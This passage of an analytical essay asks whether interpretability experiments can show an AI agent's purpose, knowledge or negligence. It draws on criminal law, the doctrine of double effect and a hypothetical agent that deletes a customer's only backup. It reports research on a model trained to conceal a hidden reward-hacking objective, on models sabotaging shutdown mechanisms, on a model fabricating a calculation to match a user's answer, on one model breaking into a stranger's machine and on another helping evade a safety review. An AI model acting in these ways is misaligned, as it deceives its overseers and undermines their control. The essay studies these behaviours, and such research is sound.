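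All of this is Anthropic's analysis of its own models, but the company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate. The September assessment also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a stranger's machine after trying eight times to abandon an impossible task. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described that model as "fundamentally confused" in CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. The model's reasoning raised the possibility of an unrelated victim in only 1 per cent of its steps. That is little evidence that it consciously ran a risk throughout, but it is enough to ask how the model responded when it considered that possibility.

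## Can it show that the harm was the model's purpose?

A model can expect a harm, or even be certain of it, without choosing the act because of it. This separates the knowing agent in the backup case from the purposeful one. To show purpose, an investigator has to show that the prospect of the loss made the agent more likely to delete the folder.

*Who Cares What You Think?* (Sarch, 2017) explains that under criminal law's rule of concurrence, the guilty state of mind must cause the prohibited act, not just accompany it. In its example, Ted wants to bomb a mosque but accepts a bribe not to and paints his fence instead. He hates his intended victims as much as before, but he has committed no crime. Similarly, finding a wish for data loss in the network would not be enough to show that the loss was the agent's purpose, because the wish might not have caused the deletion.

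### Removing the harm and rerunning the choice

The investigator can restore the agent to the moment before the delete command, remove its representation of the customer's loss, leave everything else alone and let it choose again, many times over. Any disturbance to a network can change a choice, so the experiment needs a control in which the investigator removes an unrelated representation of similar strength. The effect of the expected loss is then

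effect = P(delete | unrelated representation removed) − P(delete | loss removed)

If the agent deletes the folder in 90 per cent of the control reruns but only 20 per cent of the others, the effect is 0.7, which means that the prospect of the loss attracted the agent. A negative effect means that the prospect deterred it, as it would for the knowing agent whose weight on the loss was −1. An effect near zero is ambiguous, because it fits both an agent that did not care about the loss and the earlier agent for which the loss was a welcome bonus on top of the space.

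Another version of the experiment moves the harm instead of removing it. The investigator changes the network's representation so that a different, smaller folder appears to hold the last copy. An agent whose purpose is to destroy the data should now delete the smaller folder, while one whose purpose is only to free space should still delete the biggest folder. This version also avoids mistaking caution for a lost motive, because a cautious agent would stop or ask but would have no reason to delete the smaller folder.

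### A planned rhyme

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". An attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. This suggests that the model did not improvise until the last word and then look for a rhyme.

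The researchers then changed the plan. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model used different words in the middle of the line, leading up to "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" taken from another poem, it wrote a new line ending in "green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only when applied at the line break.

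So a represented outcome caused the model to choose the steps that led to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) splits this into two conditions. In forward planning, the representation of a future word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier text that makes the word fit. Hanna and Ameisen argue that decoding a future word from the activations establishes neither condition, because a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

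Backward planning is better evidence of purpose than foresight of the harm. The knowing agent in the backup case also represents the loss before it happens, but the loss does not shape its steps. The loss would look like an aim if the agent first cancelled that night's scheduled copy, which frees no space, and no longer did so after the investigator removed its representation of the expected loss.

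The rhyme result falls short of legal purpose in other ways. The plan covered a single line of verse, while an agent may take hundreds of actions before it does harm. Under the Code, purpose requires a "conscious object", and the experiment did not test whether the model could have reported the planned word at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues also found planned-word features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

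Other researchers have had mixed success in finding such planning in other models. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Given a prompt such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest reliably continued with "an", partly because of features for "accountant". Removing those features made "an" less likely. On couplets, however, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering altered both forward and backward planning in 23 open models.

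*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four open models with up to 2.6 billion weights. A word injected there became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines from one model, but did not change the rhyme at the end. Jacopin treats this as a limit on the original result, not a refutation, because that result came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. A court could not assume that a given network plans just because another one does.

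A second experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is closer to misconduct. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work out a calculation that included the cosine of a large number, and told it that the user had got 4. The model could not compute the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer. Because the next step would multiply by 5, it needed the cosine to be 0.8, and it presented 0.8 as though it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. This is good evidence that the model chose its steps to reach the suggested number. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion at all, so it leaves open whether the model was trying to please the user or trusted the user's arithmetic.

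### A model trained with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a chatbot to have an objective that it would conceal. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. The researchers had the chatbot read invented documents about a study that had found biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The chatbot also began to exploit biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit. For example, it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself. It also acted on new biases that the researchers described in the prompt.

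Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what Marks and colleagues had trained it to do. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective, using methods that included searching the data, testing the model's behaviour and examining features inside the network. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The training data were a large advantage because they contained the invented documents. In the backup case, the equivalent would be finding the sabotage plan in the agent's files.

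Lindsey and colleagues later looked inside the same model for the link between the objective and particular answers. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short test conversations, but in only one of the same texts when they were not laid out as conversations. This shows a standing disposition, like Ted's hatred, but not why the model gave any particular answer, since the feature was also active when the model behaved normally.

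The interventions provide that link. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias before and after the researchers inhibited the features related to reward-model biases.

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem itself | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling a user who asked about law schools to call the emergency number | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

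The researchers had never rewarded the model for the extra verse or the emergency number, so a habit learned for those outputs cannot easily explain them. The model's response to newly described biases also suggests that it chose its answers according to what it believed the reward model would score highly. Of the published experiments, this one comes closest to showing purpose in the legal sense. But the model's aim was to score well. If a user had followed its advice and ruined a soup with chocolate, the model would at most have foreseen that harm.

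### Audits in 2026

Later audits have used many more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. Audits using only ordinary conversation succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write varied texts for the target to complete, which required no access to the target's internals.

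Tools that used the models' internals raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but made almost no difference on some others. A tool that steered models towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence or could not separate it from noise.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases, and compares how thoroughly each model passed a set of validation checks with how well an auditor recovered its bias. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it were easier to audit than models that had learned from examples of it, so it is uncertain how the success rates would carry over to a goal that nobody planted.

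These audits measure whether an investigator can name a model's general tendency. A legal finding of purpose concerns one act, so a study of what caused particular answers is more relevant. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising answers from models that nobody had trained to misbehave, edited the prompts and measured how often the behaviour persisted. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly get round a safety review. The investigation traced this to a line in the system prompt instructing the model to be "direct, honest, and bold".

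The researchers then asked other AI models to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Some saw only the transcript, and others could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions of models from any of the three companies tested. The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool described the feature as causing the behaviour for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that had an effect.

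This is a serious problem for reading purpose directly from activations. A readout could list "customer", "loss" and "delete" for both the purposeful and the knowing agent. Karvonen and colleagues barred the predictors from intervening on the model because an intervention could reveal the answer. Their result therefore doesn't count against the intervention test, and is a reason to rely on it.

### Models that resist being shut down

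What looks like purpose can have a more mundane explanation. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Many readers thought this looked like self-preservation.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in this setting and concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that complying with the shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared. The same wording also stopped the resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When they removed the conflict by asking for a shutdown only after the problems were done, the models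 complied every time.

Google DeepMind's explanation, that the instructions were unclear, does not account for all the later evidence. In Palisade's published study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with shutdown up to 97 per cent of the time despite an explicit instruction not to. One possible reason is that the instruction did not specify whether it took priority over the task. But the models also obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, which is hard to explain by unclear wording. Even so, the study's title attributes the resistance to the unfinished task, and neither paper offers good evidence that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind does not rule this out, since a model with a weak wish to survive might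 still follow a clear order.

For the backup case, this suggests two easy experiments to run before examining the network's internals. The investigator can add an instruction to keep any file that has no second copy, even if the disk stays full. The investigator can also give the agent enough worthless files to delete that it can free the space without touching the backup. An agent that had misunderstood its priorities should leave the backup alone in both cases. If the agent still tries to delete the last copy when it doesn't need the space, it becomes much more plausible that the loss was its aim.

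### Purpose and motive

Purpose is the result a person is trying to bring about, and motive is the reason they want it. The debate about shutdown resistance is partly about motive. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems and one that disables it to survive are both trying to disable the script. If disabling the script were an offence that required purpose, both could meet the requirement, although an honest belief that the user would have wanted the problems finished might matter for other reasons.

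The law mostly ignores motive. In Sarch's example, a thief who steals out of hatred for the victim is guilty of the same offence as one who steals to pay for a better school for his child. An executioner who lawfully carries out a sentence commits no crime, even if he does it because he wants to see the prisoner suffer. In the backup case, an agent that destroyed the data to help a rival company would have the same grade of guilt as one that did it out of something like spite.

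Some offences include a further aim in their definition. Treason requires a purpose to aid the enemy, not just knowledge that one's conduct will do so. Kidnapping often requires an aim such as obtaining a ransom, and American hate-crime law increases the punishment when the offender acted because of the victim's race or religion. Judges may also consider motive in sentencing. For offences that require a further aim, an investigator would have to test each aim in the sequence. For example, they could remove the representation of the ransom and check whether the plan to seize the victim survived. For ordinary offences, testing the immediate aim is enough. In the model with the hidden objective, the immediate aim would be to add the verse, and the motive would be to score well with the reward model.

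### Why an intervention can mislead

Jacopin found an example of the distortion that interventions can cause in the small open models. Researchers usually describe the rhyme experiment as suppressing one word's features and injecting another's. In Jacopin's runs, the features to be suppressed were already inactive at the position where the intervention worked. Pushing them below zero therefore removed nothing and added a signal that the network had not produced. Such steering can change behaviour whether or not the network had a plan.

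The results also depend on the investigator's choices. The best strength for the intervention varied from 1 to 25 across Jacopin's combinations of models and tools. In one combination, injecting a different feature multiplied the target word's probability by 33,860 instead of 3.5, though the probability stayed under 1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues had to use six times the normal activation in an experiment on antonyms. If an expert witness could pick the strength and the feature after seeing the outcome, whether the same agent seemed purposeful might depend on who had hired the expert. The strength and the feature should therefore be fixed before the first run.

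A safer method replaces activations with ones the network produced in a nearly identical run. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, copied the activations at the line break from one into the other, and checked the rhyme of the fourth line. The rhyme changed to the other poem's in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when no activations were copied, a difference that could easily be chance. To test the agent this way, the investigator would write two inventories that differ only in whether they list a second copy, and transfer the activations from one run to the other. The transferred activations occur naturally, but their combination with the rest of the run may not.

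The test can also miss a real purpose, because the network may compensate for what the investigator removes. Lindsey and colleagues found that several pathways contributed to almost every output they studied. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one pathway went from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another went directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". If an investigator removes the representation of the expected loss at one layer, another pathway may still carry it, or a later layer may rebuild it from the inventory, which is still in the agent's context. The investigator can use a probe to check whether the representation has come back, then remove it from more layers, but each removal takes the network further from its normal state. If the agent's choice does not change, that is therefore weaker evidence against purpose than a well-controlled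 change is for it.

### Habits that training selected

Some harmful behaviour has no goal behind it at the time of the act. The chocolate recommendations in the hidden-objective model are a partial example. The researchers had trained these directly, unlike the extra verse. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues found that the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Stronger pathways led to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, and bypassed the bias features. They describe this as a "hardwired" tendency that training had produced alongside the general objective.

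The goal still had some influence, because steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables". A weak contribution can decide a close choice. But the researchers steered the features negatively, so the result may show that a strong push against chocolate changes the answer, not that the model would have said "vegetables" without the objective.

A saboteur could train the disk-cleaning agent by rewarding every run in which the last copy of something disappears. After enough training, an inventory line without a duplicate might trigger the delete command directly, with no representation of a customer losing anything. Removing the expected loss would then change nothing, because the agent would not represent one. One could still say that the habit is for destroying data, in the way that a thorn is for keeping animals off a plant, because the habit exists on account of that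 effect. But purpose under the Code requires a conscious object, which the saboteur has and the agent does not. Section 2.01 allows a habitual movement to count as a voluntary act, which establishes only that the actor did it, not what the actor meant to cause.

An investigator can tell such a habit from a goal by breaking the link between the act and the harm. For example, the agent could learn that deleted folders now stay in a recycle bin for thirty days, and that only a separate command erases them permanently. An agent that wants the data gone should switch to that command, while one with the habit would probably keep using the old one, as the first CoinRun agent ran past the coin to the end of the level.

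It is also possible that neither the agent nor the developer had the loss as a purpose. For example, a developer might reward the agent only for freeing space on servers that keep a single copy of duplicate files, like those described earlier. Training would then favour deleting last copies because that frees more space, and the customer's loss would play no part in selecting the habit. The developer could still be reckless if it had realised that the reward carried this risk, or negligent if it should have.

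## Can it tell harm used as a means from harm foreseen as a side effect?

An agent can aim at a harm as a step towards something else, without wanting it for its own sake. A pilot who bombs a city to break the enemy's morale needs civilians to die. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may be equally certain that the same number of civilians will die, but his plan would work just as well if they all survived. Many people think that only the factory raid could be permissible. The agent in the backup case might destroy the customer's data as a means of finishing its task, or only as a side effect of finishing it.

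### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect separates the two pilots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had held that killing an attacker to save oneself could only come from excessive self-love. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, of which the person intends only one. A man who fights off an attacker may intend to save his own life, and the attacker's death is then "beside the intention", provided that he uses no more force than he needs.

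Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In Joseph Mangan's version of 1949, a person may do something that will have both a good and a bad effect if

- the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
- the person intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
- there is a serious enough reason to allow the bad effect.

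Plausible modern versions of the doctrine of double effect also require the person to try to keep the harm small. Michael Walzer argued that this can mean accepting extra risk or giving up some of the benefit. Traditional Catholic applications absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions may require only a stronger justification for harm used as a means than for harm foreseen as a side effect.

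A harm is not excused just because it is a side effect. Otherwise, a doctor could treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Harm used as a means is not always wrong either, since a surgeon may amputate a leg to save a life. When the agent knowingly deletes the last copy to free disk space, the loss is a side effect, but the agent would still fail the doctrine's conditions. Some free space is a poor reason to destroy a customer's only backup, and the agent could have compressed the folder instead.

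Much of the modern argument about the doctrine concerns the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 article by Philippa Foot. Many people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one, but may not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. Double effect offers an explanation, because only the man on the footbridge is part of the plan. Foot thought such cases were better explained by the duty not to injure people being stricter than the duty to help them. In 1989, Warren Quinn kept double effect but revised its distinction, asking whether an agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose. He called this direct agency and thought harm caused this way needs a larger benefit to justify it.

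Judith Jarvis Thomson, who devised the footbridge case, and T. M. Scanlon deny that intention affects whether an act is permissible. On Thomson's view, a pilot deciding whether he may drop his bombs needs to consider the target and the likely deaths, not his own motives. Scanlon accepts that an intention can reveal a fault in how a person reasoned, but not that it can make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. If they are right, no evidence from inside a network could show whether a deletion was permissible. Such evidence would still matter for guilt, because the grades of guilt describe the state of mind of whoever acted.

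### Where the law relies on the distinction

The law treats a chosen means as intended even if the person regrets it. Ashton cites a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption, and the court held that he had intended to corrupt a public official. The Code's phrase "conscious object" also fits a result that someone brings about as a step in a plan, so harm used as a means falls under purpose, while a practically certain side effect falls under knowledge.

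The distinction matters for destroying property but not for homicide, where both pilots would be guilty of murder unless something justified the killing.

The U.S. Supreme Court used this distinction in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), in which three New York doctors and three dying patients challenged the state's ban on assisting suicide. They argued that the state treated dying patients unequally, because those on life support could hasten death by having it removed, while others could not hasten theirs with prescribed drugs. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, citing causation and intent. It reasoned that a patient who refuses treatment dies of the disease, while one who takes lethal drugs dies of the drugs. It also reasoned that a doctor who gives strong painkillers may intend only to ease pain, even if they shorten the patient's life, but a doctor who assists a suicide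 necessarily intends the patient's death.

LSU Law's *Right to Pain Relief* reproduces a passage in which the Court distinguished acts done "because of" an end from acts done "in spite of" foreseen consequences. The Court borrowed a judge's example of General Eisenhower, who knew many of the soldiers he sent to Normandy would die, but whose purpose was to liberate Europe.

The Court also used this reasoning to defend terminal sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious without artificial food or water. Timothy Quill, one of the doctors in the case, and his coauthors Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock replied that doctors withdraw the food and water in order to hasten death, so double effect would forbid the practice. The painkiller example is also weak, because palliative-care research does not support the belief that properly used opioids tend to hasten death. *The Double Life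 of Double Effect* (McIntyre, 2004) separates the doctrine from other ways of using "I did not intend it" to help justify an act.

English murder law blurs the line between harm used as a means and harm foreseen as a side effect. In the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998), a father had thrown his baby son onto a hard surface in anger, killing him. The trial judge told the jury they could find intention if he had recognised a substantial risk of serious injury, which would have made a form of recklessness enough for murder. The Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Under the direction they approved, a jury may not find intention in such a case unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this. In a later appeal, which the solicitors' association LCCSA summarises, the court held that *Woollin* had not made such foresight equivalent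 to intention, so a jury may infer intention from it but does not have to.

Ashton reports a limit on this kind of intention proposed by the legal scholar J. C. Smith. A father throws his child from a burning house, knowing the fall will cause grievous injury, because the child would otherwise die. Smith thought the father should not count as intending a result he is acting to avoid. But the father is trying to prevent a death, and it is less clear that he is trying to avoid the injury. Double effect seems to explain the case better, since the injury does nothing to save the child. Even with a perfect reading of what an agent foresaw, an English jury would not know how to decide such a case.

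In the trial that led to another English appeal, *R v Moloney*, the judge reminded jurors that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see his intent. An investigator can do something like that with a network by examining its internals, but first has to know what harm used as a means would look like there.

### A structural test

A harm is a means if the agent's plan would fail without it. An investigator can block the harm, leave the rest of the plan in place and see whether the agent would still reach its goal. In the backup case, suppose a second copy exists on another server. Deleting the folder would still free the space, but the customer would lose nothing, so the loss in the original case was a side effect.

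Now suppose that the agent's task is to pass a security check, which fails while any unencrypted copy of the customer's data exists on any company machine. The agent deletes the folder, which again holds the only copy. With a second unencrypted copy, the customer would have lost nothing but the check would have failed, so the loss looks like a means.

Ward and colleagues' definition gives similar results. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the payout, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. A robot that fetches coffee intends every necessary step, including getting the beans and preventing anyone from switching it off before it finishes.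 Ward and colleagues also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a causal path to something the agent values.

They also tried this on GPT-4, telling it to make a user say "banana" and adding that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 hinted at a fruit that monkeys like. When the user said "monkey", it wrote that the first step was complete and steered the conversation towards "banana". Getting the user to say "monkey" was a means, and the model stopped pursuing it once the user had said the word. This was an easy case, since the prompt stated the causal link and the model wrote out its reasoning. An agent reading a disk inventory would have to work out the link for itself.

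The test has to follow the agent's own plan, which may not match the facts. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, an agent facing the security check might delete the folder because it wrongly believes that the check measures disk usage. Passing the check did require the file to be gone, but the agent's plan did not depend on that.

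An investigator should therefore change what the agent believes, for example by replacing its representation of "no other copy" with "another unencrypted copy", and see whether it still expects to pass the check. The usual doubts about interventions apply. The agent's behaviour provides another test, because people who intend a result adjust their conduct to bring it about, as the philosopher of action Michael Bratman argued. If the agent deletes the folder to pass the check and then learns of a second unencrypted copy, it should find and delete that one too, whereas an agent that needs space on one server has no reason to touch a copy on another.

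### Automating the doctrine

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine in formal logic so that a program can check an action against it. The action must not be forbidden, and its net benefit must exceed a threshold. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect may be a means to a good one. Because it requires difficult reasoning about alternatives, they left out the condition that the agent would rather not have had to act.

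Their definition of a means can be simplified as follows. An effect f is a means to a later effect g if

Γ ⊢ g, but Γ without f's entities ⊢ not g

Here Γ is all the information given to the program about the situation, and ⊢ means that the conclusion follows logically. The "entities" are the people and things involved in f, and the program deletes every statement that mentions them.

The program was tested on two trolley problems in which the agent can save two people at the cost of a third. It approved diverting the trolley onto the third person's track and rejected pushing that person in front of it. The two cases differed only in the condition about means. If the third person is removed from the description, switching tracks still saves the two, but there is nobody to push.

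Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition imperfect. They think it still works when the two effects involve the same object, but concede that it is then less intuitive. For example, if someone breaks a window with a bat, removing the window from the description also removes the breakage. The definition would give the wrong answer in the backup case. The customer's loss involves the data, and without the data there would be no folder to delete and no space to free, so the program would classify the loss as a means even in the ordinary disk-space task. Adding a second copy avoids this because it prevents the loss without removing anything.

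The program also takes the agent's intentions as given. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain why it needs them with an example of two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. Nobody could tell the cars apart by their actions in that situation, so Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that a complete black box cannot be verified. Access to a network's weights is not enough, because an investigator still has to find out which effects the network intends.

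### The closeness problem

The security check requires that no unencrypted copy exists, but not that the customer lose anything. The table shows what would happen in three situations if the agent deleted the folder.

| What else exists | Disk-space task | Security task | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other copy | Space freed | Check passed | Loses the data |
| A second unencrypted copy | Space freed | Check failed | Keeps the data |
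| A second encrypted copy | Space freed | Check passed | Keeps the data |

Whether the loss looks like a means or a side effect can depend on how the investigator blocks it. If the investigator keeps an unencrypted copy, the agent fails the check, so the loss looks like a means to passing. If the copy is encrypted, the agent still passes, so the loss looks like a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. In a story Foot discussed, a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave traps a group of explorers, who can escape only by blowing him up. They could claim that they needed him out of the way, not dead. Jonathan Bennett observed that a pilot who bombs a city to break morale needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If people can describe their means this narrowly, almost no killing counts as intended.

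Quinn's account avoids the problem by not requiring the agent to intend the harm itself. Whether it separates the two tasks depends on what counts as involving the customer. If deleting the customer's file is enough, both tasks involve the customer directly. If the agent must use the file because it contains that customer's data, only the security task does. An investigator could test why the agent deletes the file by offering it an equally large folder of temporary files to delete instead. Deleting that folder would free the same space but would not help an agent pass the check. But a finding of direct agency would not establish purpose under the Code, which requires that the loss itself be the agent's conscious object. The account also treats a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to protect others as acting directly, so it makes some admired acts harder to justify.

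Another solution, based on Halpern's rule for causal models, is to treat two events as one if the agent cannot imagine one without the other. If the network's activations never represented "no unencrypted copy" separately from "customer loses the data", the agent probably could not have intended the first without the second, and the loss was part of its means. But this makes guilt depend on the agent's concepts, because an agent that distinguishes the two events would escape a finding of purpose that a cruder agent would receive for the same act.

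English law takes a third approach in murder cases by letting the jury find intention if the result was virtually certain. The explorers could not then defend themselves by saying they only wanted the man moved. But this approach gives up the distinction between means and virtually certain side effects, so it would also allow a finding of intention in the disk-space task. It does not help with an offence such as criminal mischief, where the Code punishes purpose much more severely than knowledge.

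Internal evidence could settle part of the question. If removing the representation of the customer's loss leaves the agent's choice unchanged, but removing "an unencrypted copy remains" stops it from deleting the file, that would be evidence that it acted under the narrower description. The investigator could also offer a command that encrypts the file just as easily. An agent that only wants to pass the check has no reason to prefer deletion, and one that still prefers it may want the loss. These tests could also expose an agent that made up the narrow description afterwards, if that description played no part in its choice.

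But no measurement can show whether the narrow description should count as an excuse. In the security task, an investigator might establish that the agent aimed to leave no unencrypted copies and knew that the customer would lose everything. Judges who knew all the relevant facts about the agent's state of mind could still disagree about whether the loss was part of its purpose. Scanning the explorers' brains would not settle their case either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution to the problem has emerged.

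### Experiments on people

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a 2007 study in which Marc Hauser and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge according to the doctrine of double effect by giving many participants a set of trolley problems. The participants' choices followed the doctrine regardless of their ethical views, their backgrounds or the order of the problems. One problem fits the doctrine less well, because most people accept switching the trolley even though the harm serves as a means. To account for such cases, Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect, which allows a harm that helps to bring about the good result as long as the agent does not act in order to cause the harm.

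Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found in 2015 that people's judgments also depend on what they think the agent intended. But Joshua Knobe showed that people are also more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. If someone diverts a trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower, observers may say that he intended the worker's death. They may deny this of someone who does the same thing to save five people, even though the worker's death has the same causal role in both cases.

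Such disapproval, like the severity of the harm, could bias people who label an agent's logs, so the labels for a probe that detects means should come from the structure of the task, as they do in the table. People may also judge machines differently from humans. In an experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cite, people's moral judgments of a dilemma depended on whether a human or a robot had to act.

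### Experiments on language models

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) presents 50 scenarios, each in eight versions that vary whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios from templates. It could not reliably tell means from side effects while writing them, so the researchers generated the two kinds separately and supervised that stage.

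One hundred people then rated ten scenarios with mild harms. They found harm as a means less permissible than harm as a side effect, and more often judged that the agent had intended it. Whether the harm was avoidable had a larger estimated effect than whether it was a means or a side effect, both on permissibility (0.24 against 0.09) and on intention (0.33 against 0.19). GPT-4 and Claude 2 showed the same pattern. The two models' ratings were less correlated on intention (0.30) than on permissibility (0.63).

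The wording weakens this evidence. In one scenario, an architect renovates a park "as a means to improve" its facilities, which requires temporarily depriving residents of the park. Because the wording is explicit, a reader does not have to infer that the harm is a means. The harm is also probably not a means, since the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the facilities. The closeness problem therefore affects the benchmark's labels.

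Later studies suggest that such ratings are unstable. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), irrelevant emotional text in the prompt shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 per cent. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion reversed up to 20 per cent of the judgments in one dataset, and that smaller models shifted more. *CORDA* (2026) gives models the footbridge case with a ranked list of rules, such as a ban on direct physical harm followed by an instruction to minimise the number of people harmed. A model's choice may therefore reflect the ranking and not any view of its own about harm used as a means.

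Even stable ratings would not be evidence of a model's own intentions. A model that calls Noor's harm intentional has classified a story, perhaps by drawing on the many discussions of such cases in its training data. Its answer shows nothing about why it deleted a folder. Likewise, a person can act with a clear purpose without having heard of double effect, or explain the doctrine well and still use someone as a means. At most, good performance on these tests makes it more plausible that the model can represent the distinction in some form.

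Researchers have to test the model's own choices instead. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) comes closer, because it places models in situations where a harmful act would protect a goal, such as threatening to reveal someone's embarrassing mistake or disabling a hospital's patient-monitoring system for an hour. Some versions state the facts but leave the model to infer the harm, as the agent must do with the inventory. To apply the structural test, researchers could pair each situation with one in which the same harm is only a side effect of a useful act, then block the harm in both and see which choices change.

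## Can negligence be found inside a network?

An investigator can search a network for the aim, belief or estimate of risk that would indicate purpose, knowledge or recklessness. Negligence has no corresponding internal state. Simons (2003), in *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, quotes the drafters' remark that negligence "does not involve a state of awareness". To find it, an investigator would have to show that the agent was unaware of the risk, then compare the agent with a reasonable person, a standard that comes from outside the network.

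### Showing that awareness was missing

If a probe for "this may be the last copy" detects nothing in the agent's activations before the agent deletes the folder, the agent may not have considered the risk, or the probe may have been applied to the wrong layer or trained on the wrong concept.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether language models represent the options they are about to reject. The probe fell far short of the success criterion, which Sion had fixed in advance. On matched pairs of problems it scored 0.020, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 0.195. Sion then redesigned the test so that a probe could not find the rejected option by elimination. The score was 52.1 per cent, statistically no better than guessing, even though the control checks had passed. Sion does not conclude that the models ignored the rejected options, because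 a failed search is evidence only about that probe and those problems.

*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) applies the same rule to interventions. If changing the activations does not affect behaviour, the right conclusion is "not established", because the information may take an untested path.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) is more optimistic and treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though not conclusive, evidence that the information is absent. How strong depends on how often the probes succeed when the information is there. Let π be the probability, before the test, that the agent considered the risk, s the share of such cases that the probe detects, and f its rate of false alarms. Then

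P(considered the risk | nothing found) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

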